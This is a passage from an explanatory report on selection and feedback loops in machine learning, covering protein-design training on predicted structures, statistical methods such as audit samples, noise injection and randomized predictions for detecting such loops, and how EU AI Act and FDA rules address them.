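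Models trained on experimental structures recovered 34.1% to 43.8% of the sequence, while those trained on predicted structures recovered 17.2% to 27.8%. The experimental and predicted structures of each protein differed by about 0.2 ångströms on average, roughly an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. Both training sets contained the same proteins, so the lower recovery can't have come from missing kinds of protein.

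Tan and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to predictions that are too regular. The angles and distances between atoms vary more in real structures, with some well outside the usual range, while AlphaFold2's predictions cluster tightly around typical values. A design model can learn to rely on tiny regularities that real proteins don't have. AlphaFold2 also worked out each shape from the sequence, so its atom positions may contain faint clues to the sequence the design model has to predict. The models that did best with experimental data tended to lose the most, which makes sense if they are better at picking up such clues.

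Their proposed correction is a small model called DeSAE (Debiasing Structure AutoEncoder). To train it, they took experimental structures and damaged 10% of the amino acids in each, moving one atom to the average position of its three neighbors in the protein's backbone. DeSAE learned to restore the original. They then ran it on AlphaFold2's predictions to make them look more like experimental structures, and trained the design models again. On a second test set, the share of the sequence recovered was:

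| Design model | Trained on experimental structures | Trained on predictions | Trained on corrected predictions | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StructGNN | 32.6% | 26.0% | 30.0% | 60% |
| GraphTrans | 32.8% | 27.1% | 30.6% | 62% |
| GVP | 34.8% | 24.4% | 31.2% | 65% |
| ProteinMPNN | 42.3% | 26.5% | 35.2% | 55% |
| PiFold | 43.7% | 17.7% | 35.4% | 68% |

The correction recovers more than half of the loss for every model, but all five still do better with experimental structures. Training DeSAE on the whole PDB instead of about 20,000 structures added at most 0.6 percentage points. DeSAE adjusts only the backbone, not the side chains that distinguish one amino acid from another.

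These results are compatible with SeedFold's. Predicting a protein's overall shape requires less precision than inferring its amino acids from the exact positions of its atoms. SeedFold was also trained on experimental structures half of the time, while Tan and colleagues trained each design model on one kind of structure. A mixture might have worked much better. They also tested the models on experimental structures, which favors models trained on them. Designers often work with software-generated shapes, so the scores don't directly show how many designs would fold correctly in a laboratory.

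DeSAE depends on experimental structures to learn what real proteins look like. It can make a prediction's geometry more realistic, but it has little information about protein families whose structures laboratories have never solved, which are the families where developers most need predictions.

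## Ways to detect a selection loop

Tests on newly deposited protein structures can't show how well a model does on proteins whose structures nobody has solved. Ordinary validation has the same weakness whenever a selector has shaped the data, because the test data that developers hold back went through the same selector as the training data.

Suppose a selector reads 10,000 records and keeps 300, of which 100 are relevant. A later model learns from these 300 and finds 95% of the relevant records in tests on a held-back portion. If the selector wrongly rejected another 95 relevant records that the later model would also miss, the model's true recall is 95 in 195, or 49%, but no analysis of the 300 records could reveal this.

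Monitoring data for changes over time isn't enough to detect a selection loop. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard monitors can detect a change in incoming data but can't tell whether the model caused it. Once a loop has settled, there is no change to detect. The risk score that settled at 28.6% in an earlier example exactly matches its patients' admission rate, so a monitor would detect no error. Lost users are also hard to notice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that a speech recognition system that has driven away non-native speakers gets no more data from them.

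Detection therefore needs either information that the selector didn't choose or some deliberate variation in what the selector does.

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside count | A registry that the selector didn't shape | Which groups are too rare in the dataset | The cause |
| Audit sample | A reliable check of random rejects | How many items the selector missed | Whether later models inherit the gap |
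| Noise in live scores | Control of the model and many predictions | Whether scores affect later scores | Items far from any cut-off |
| Random selection or predictions | Permission to treat some cases at random | The selector's effect on data or outcomes | Small effects, and effects that cancel out |
| Before and after | Comparable data from before deployment | A change at the time of deployment | Other causes from the same time |
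| Provenance records | Logging from the start | Which items a model touched | What would have happened without the model |

### Comparison with an outside count

The easiest check is to compare a dataset with a count from another source, such as a disease registry. If group B makes up 20% of the patients in the registry but 14% of those in a trial, something has distorted the trial's data. The selector may not be the cause, because the database query, the patients' doctors and the patients themselves also affect who enrols.

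Counting patients at every step narrows down the cause. Suppose B's share is 19% after the query, 15% after the screening tool and 14% after consent. Most of the drop happens at the tool. But if B patients meet the trial's criteria less often, a tool that makes no mistakes would produce the same drop. Only checking the patients it rejected can distinguish the two explanations. The registry also has to be independent of the selector. A registry of diagnosed patients isn't independent if a model influences who gets diagnosed.

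Some hospital software has this kind of check built in. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that tracks how well the data cover different groups, gaps in performance between groups, and drift in how accurate the scores are as percentages. If a model breaches the limits, the platform retests it in silent mode, where it runs in the background and clinicians can't see its output, and goes back to an earlier version if the problem persists. Silent mode is useful for detecting loops because the output can't affect what clinicians do, but it doesn't repair records from when they could see it.

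### Audit samples

An audit sample is a random sample of what the selector rejected, which people check by other means. In the opening example, the selector rejected 9,700 records. If reviewers check 300 of these at random and find nothing relevant, they can say with 95% confidence only that the selector missed no more than about 95 relevant records. If it had missed 95, a random sample of 300 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. Recall could therefore be as low as 51% (100 of 195 relevant records).

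If *N* is the number of rejects and *n* the number checked, the chance of finding none of *m* missed records is approximately

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^m$$

The largest *m* for which this chance is still at least 5% is the upper limit on what the selector could have missed. The table gives that limit for audits of different sizes that find nothing relevant:

| Rejects checked | Relevant records that could still be missing | Lowest plausible recall |
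|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 27 | 79% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 89% |
| About 3,800 | 5 | 95% |

Because relevant records are rare, ruling out six or more misses means checking almost two fifths of the rejects, which removes much of the benefit of having a selector. If the audit of 300 rejects does find relevant records, it gives an estimate of how many were missed as well as an upper limit. Two relevant records in 300 would suggest about 65 among all the rejects, and a recall of about 61%.

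Checking the rejects that came closest to passing is a good way to find errors, but an inefficient way to show that few relevant records were missed. Suppose reviewers read the 1,000 highest-scoring rejects and a random 300 of the other 8,700, and again find nothing. Up to 85 relevant records could still be missing, only slightly fewer than the earlier 95, even though reviewers have read more than four times as many records. The selector's most serious errors may be among the records it scored lowest.

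Pooling audits across reviews works better. If a review group checks 300 rejects in each of ten reviews of this size and finds no relevant records, the limit is again about 95 missed records, but for all ten reviews combined. If the reviews found 1,000 relevant records in total, average recall is at least 91%. One review could still have much lower recall, so pooling doesn't replace the testing within each review that RAISE recommends for some uses.

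An audit also needs a more accurate check than the selector. For a study, reading the full text may be enough. For a patient, the check may be an invasive test that doctors couldn't justify giving to a random sample of people a model has classified as healthy. A second language model would be an easier but weaker check, since models tend to miss the same papers.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes another inexpensive check for medical imaging. Coombs and colleagues use a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports, compare them with an imaging model's predictions across several facilities, and let local staff investigate the disagreements. The extracted diagnoses can be wrong. If the radiologist saw the imaging model's prediction before writing the report, the diagnoses and predictions will agree more often than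 they should. Patients who never had a scan have no report to check.

Relevant records that an audit finds among the rejects can also serve as a test set for later models. If a later model finds 90% of the relevant records that the selector kept but only 40% of those it rejected, both models miss many of the same records. The later model may have learned to miss them from its training data, or they may be hard for any model to find. Training another version on randomly chosen records would help distinguish between these explanations.

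### Noise in live predictions

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) looks for the feedback itself, whereas audits look for missing items. Its example is a search engine that scores how likely each result is to be news. If the engine promotes results with high scores, people click on them more, and the clicks raise the scores further. A result's scores today and tomorrow would be similar even without this effect, so a correlation between them doesn't show that there is a loop.

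Their solution is to add a small random number to each prediction before anyone uses it, and to keep a record of that number. Nothing else in the world depends on it. If tomorrow's predictions tend to be higher where today's noise was positive, today's predictions must have affected tomorrow's. In the simplest version, a published prediction raises the next one in proportion to its size:

$$\hat y_{t+1} = \hat y^{\,0}_{t+1} + \beta\,(\hat y_t + \nu_t)$$

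Here *ŷ<sub>t</sub>* is today's prediction, *ν<sub>t</sub>* is the noise, and *ŷ⁰<sub>t+1</sub>* is what tomorrow's prediction would have been if nobody had used today's. The strength of the feedback is *β*, and the estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_{t+1}, \nu_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(\nu_t)}$$

If adding 0.1 to today's scores makes tomorrow's 0.03 higher on average, *β* is 0.3.

The standard error of this estimate is about *s*/(*σ*√*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of tomorrow's predictions, *σ* is that of the noise and *n* is the number of predictions. With *s* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the standard error is 0.03 for 100,000 predictions and 0.32 for 1,000, so a search engine could easily detect a *β* of 0.3 but a small clinic could not. Wager and colleagues reduce the error by first subtracting from each of tomorrow's predictions the value they would expect given today's,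 so that only the unexplained variation counts. They also extend the method to feedback that isn't proportional, including sudden jumps.

Their pilot study used a classifier from a working search engine, which was about to be connected more closely to other predictive systems. They took about 100,000 records from old log files rather than looking for feedback in live use. They used half the records to fit the model and added artificial feedback to the other half. Over five simulated periods, half a dozen rules raised certain features at random after a high prediction. The method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though the rules broke its assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. However, they had specified where to expect a jump. The pilot therefore shows that the method can find deliberately added feedback at a noise level the system could tolerate.

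Researchers can use this method without knowing how the feedback travels, which is a major advantage for detecting hidden loops. The effect could pass through several other models and still show up.

The test would need some changes to work on a selection loop, because the model in the pilot stayed fixed, while a selection loop works through retraining. If each record gets its own random noise, the effects will mostly average out when a new model learns from all the records together. The noise would probably have to be the same for a whole category, such as every patient at one clinic or every abstract of one type, and the number of categories would then limit the test's precision. Small noise also changes the decision only for items near a cut-off. The selector would still exclude an item it scores far below the cut-off, so the test can't measure the effect of including that item.

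### Random selection and random predictions

Larger random changes give clearer answers. A hospital can randomly assign patients to screening with or without the selector, as in the RECTIFIER trial, and compare the resulting datasets. A review group could do the same with its new reviews. Choosing at random from the same candidates also provides a useful baseline, as in the citation experiments.

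Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, apply randomization to the predictions themselves. Their test, which can run before anyone trains a model, gives each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, waits for the outcome, and compares the two groups. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the predictions affect them. They estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

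$$N = \frac{2\chi^2\,\bar\alpha\,(1-\bar\alpha)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}$$

where *α₀* and *α₁* are the rates of the outcome under the two predictions, *ᾱ* is the average of the two, and *χ²* is 3.84 for the usual 5% significance threshold. At this size, the expected difference only just reaches the threshold, so the test would detect it about half the time. The usual target of an 80% chance takes about twice as many cases.

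The same arithmetic applies to any two percentages, including a group's share of the people enrolled:

| Difference to detect | Cases per group, 50% chance | Cases per group, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions of 40% or 20% | 40 | 80 |
| Emergencies of 10% or 8% | 1,570 | 3,210 |
| Group B's share of a dataset at 20% or 16.3% | 830 | 1,700 |

The last row uses the selector from the first worked example. Detecting the change in B's share would take hundreds of enrolled patients in each arm, far more than the RECTIFIER trial had. Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects too small to detect with the available cases "regions of indistinguishability". Their simple version of the test also assumes that a prediction affects everyone alike. If a high risk score helped half the patients and harmed the other half, the averages could be the same.

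Testing with random predictions would rarely be acceptable in medicine because it would give doctors meaningless scores, whereas a hold-out set only withholds scores from them.

A related method, CheckerBoard, tests whether predictions change who or what turns up next. It divides a feature such as age into bands and forces the prediction to be 1 in some bands and 0 in the others. After a fixed number of cases, it swaps the 1s and 0s. If people in a band become more common whenever that band gets a favorable prediction, the predictions are attracting them. Because the pattern keeps switching, the method can separate this effect from most outside trends.

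Gower-Winter and colleagues tested CheckerBoard on streams of 100,000 simulated cases and on three datasets to which they had added feedback. It detected strong loops well but raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs with no loop, despite a significance threshold of 1%. Detection got worse as an ordinary model handled more of the cases, as one would have to in a real system. Fybish and Susnjak write that deliberately misclassifying people may be infeasible or unethical.

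The bigger problem is the lack of real examples. In 2024, Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected this kind of change. The 2013 pilot and the CheckerBoard tests both used feedback that the researchers had added. In hospitals, review groups and archives, the published checks, such as Cleveland Clinic's audit of 200 rejected patients, each cover a single link in the loop.

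### Data from before and after deployment

Where randomization is impossible, an organization can compare data from before and after it introduced a selector, but other changes over the same period can distort the comparison. Suppose group B's share of trial participants falls from 20% to 15% after a hospital starts using a screening tool. At a similar hospital without the tool, B's share falls from 21% to 19% over the same period. Subtracting that two-point drop leaves three points that the tool might explain, provided B's share would otherwise have changed by the same amount at both hospitals.

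A useful check is to repeat the analysis with a false start date, as Mohnen and Gans did for AlphaFold2. If the data seem to change at that date, before anyone had introduced the selector, the method is picking up an older trend. Introducing a selector at different sites in random order makes the comparison much stronger.

Overall accuracy can hide changes in particular groups, so it is better to compare performance within each group. Fybish and Susnjak describe a framework by Feng and colleagues that monitors healthcare models this way. The framework relies on strong assumptions about cause and effect and may require preparatory studies. A rising false positive rate is another possible warning sign.

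Before-and-after comparisons work best for an organization's first model. When a hospital replaces an older model, the "before" data may already contain that model's effects, as with Scotland's admissions score. An organization should therefore save a sample of candidates and outcomes before it starts using its first selector.

### Records of which items a model touched

All of these methods are easier if someone has recorded what the model did. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) proposes that the record of each prediction include at least the data the model used, the model's version, its forecast, the rule that turned the forecast into an action, the action, the circumstances (including any human override), and the outcome. For a selection loop, the record would also have to list the rejected items and each item's chance of selection. Otherwise nobody could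 draw an audit sample later or weight the data correctly.

Such a record shows that the model was involved, but not what effect it had. Xie and colleagues give the example of a shop whose software predicts that a product will run out. The shop reorders early and sales stay level. The log shows the forecast and the order, but not whether the product would have run out without them. To find that out, analysts need variation in what the shop did, or assumptions about how demand behaves.

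Developers can use the records to test directly whether a gap carries over into later models. They can train a model once on all the data and once without the items that an earlier model selected or wrote, and then compare the results. They should also train a version with the same number of items removed at random, because a smaller dataset can change a model by itself. This would be very expensive for a large language model but would cost little for a screening classifier.

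Without records, a mistake can become impossible to trace. In *The Self-Fulfilling Algorithm*, O'Hanlon (2026) writes as a hospital librarian who helps clinicians find the studies behind a recommendation. O'Hanlon warns that if a wrong AI result has entered those studies, even the most careful search will not flag it, and it will look like consensus. Mistakes should be easier to trace in the Protein Data Bank than in most archives, because its entries usually list any starting structure that researchers used.

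The information needed to detect a selection loop is often split between organizations. Xie and colleagues note that forecasting, decisions and logging tend to happen in separate systems, sometimes at separate organizations, and *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that data silos can limit monitoring after deployment. For example, a company that trains a model on published trial data may have no access to the screening logs of the hospital that ran the trial.

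### What the EU AI Act requires

Two articles of the EU AI Act deal with feedback loops in *high-risk* systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test these systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, but the Act sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs, and take measures against them.

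Deman (2026), a legal working paper, argues that Article 10 is mainly about preventing bias before a system goes on the market and does little about bias that arises afterwards. Article 15 partly fills that gap. For high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market, it requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of biased outputs influencing future inputs. This clearly covers a model that updates itself from its own results, but it is less clear whether it covers a fixed model that its developers later replace with a retrained one, which is how most of the medical models described earlier work.

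Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one standard as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

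Many selectors will remain outside these rules. Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing and access to essential services. It might cover a score that decides who can get a public healthcare service. Software that reads mammograms can qualify as a medical device, which is another route into the rules. Tools that choose studies or references fit neither route. The Act also exempts systems built and used only for scientific research, according to the text in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws. General-purpose language models have separate rules, so Article 10 doesn't govern how their developers filter training text. Even for medical devices, the European Commission can limit the requirements where product law already gives equal protection.

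Loops that run through another organization's model are even harder to address. Article 10 doesn't specify whose outputs have to influence the inputs, and it requires developers to consider where their data came from. So a developer who knew that a screening tool had shaped a trial's data would have good reason to examine the tool's effect. But the Act doesn't entitle that developer to the hospital's screening logs. It requires written agreements only with suppliers whose models, tools or services go into the high-risk system, and it mostly exempts free open-source tools. A hospital that published a dataset years earlier would not normally be such a supplier.

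Monitoring AI systems after sale is another way to detect a selection loop. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to collect data on how they perform in use and, where relevant, to analyze how they interact with other AI systems. This analysis could cover a hidden loop if the developer knows that the other system exists.

The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to check whether a selector misses more people from one ethnic group. This check requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The new rules let hospitals and other users of AI process such data when strictly necessary to find and correct serious bias, and they mention cases where outputs influence later inputs. They also state that this permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

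### Planned updates under US rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 lets the FDA approve future changes to a medical device when it approves the device. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan*. Under guidance that the FDA finalized for AI devices in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model within those limits without applying again each time. The plan is optional, and significant changes outside it generally need a new review.

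In such a plan, a manufacturer could guard against selection loops by committing to audit rejected cases before each update, or to retrain only on records from sites that don't use the device. But the plan covers only the manufacturer's own device, not other models that may have influenced the records. Also, software that only screens studies or suggests references isn't normally a medical device.

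Monitoring after approval is also uncommon. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for it. They call for separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for declines in performance. Both kinds of test would still need cases that the device didn't help choose. If the new test data come only from patients the device flagged, an update can pass every test in its plan and still miss the same patients as before.
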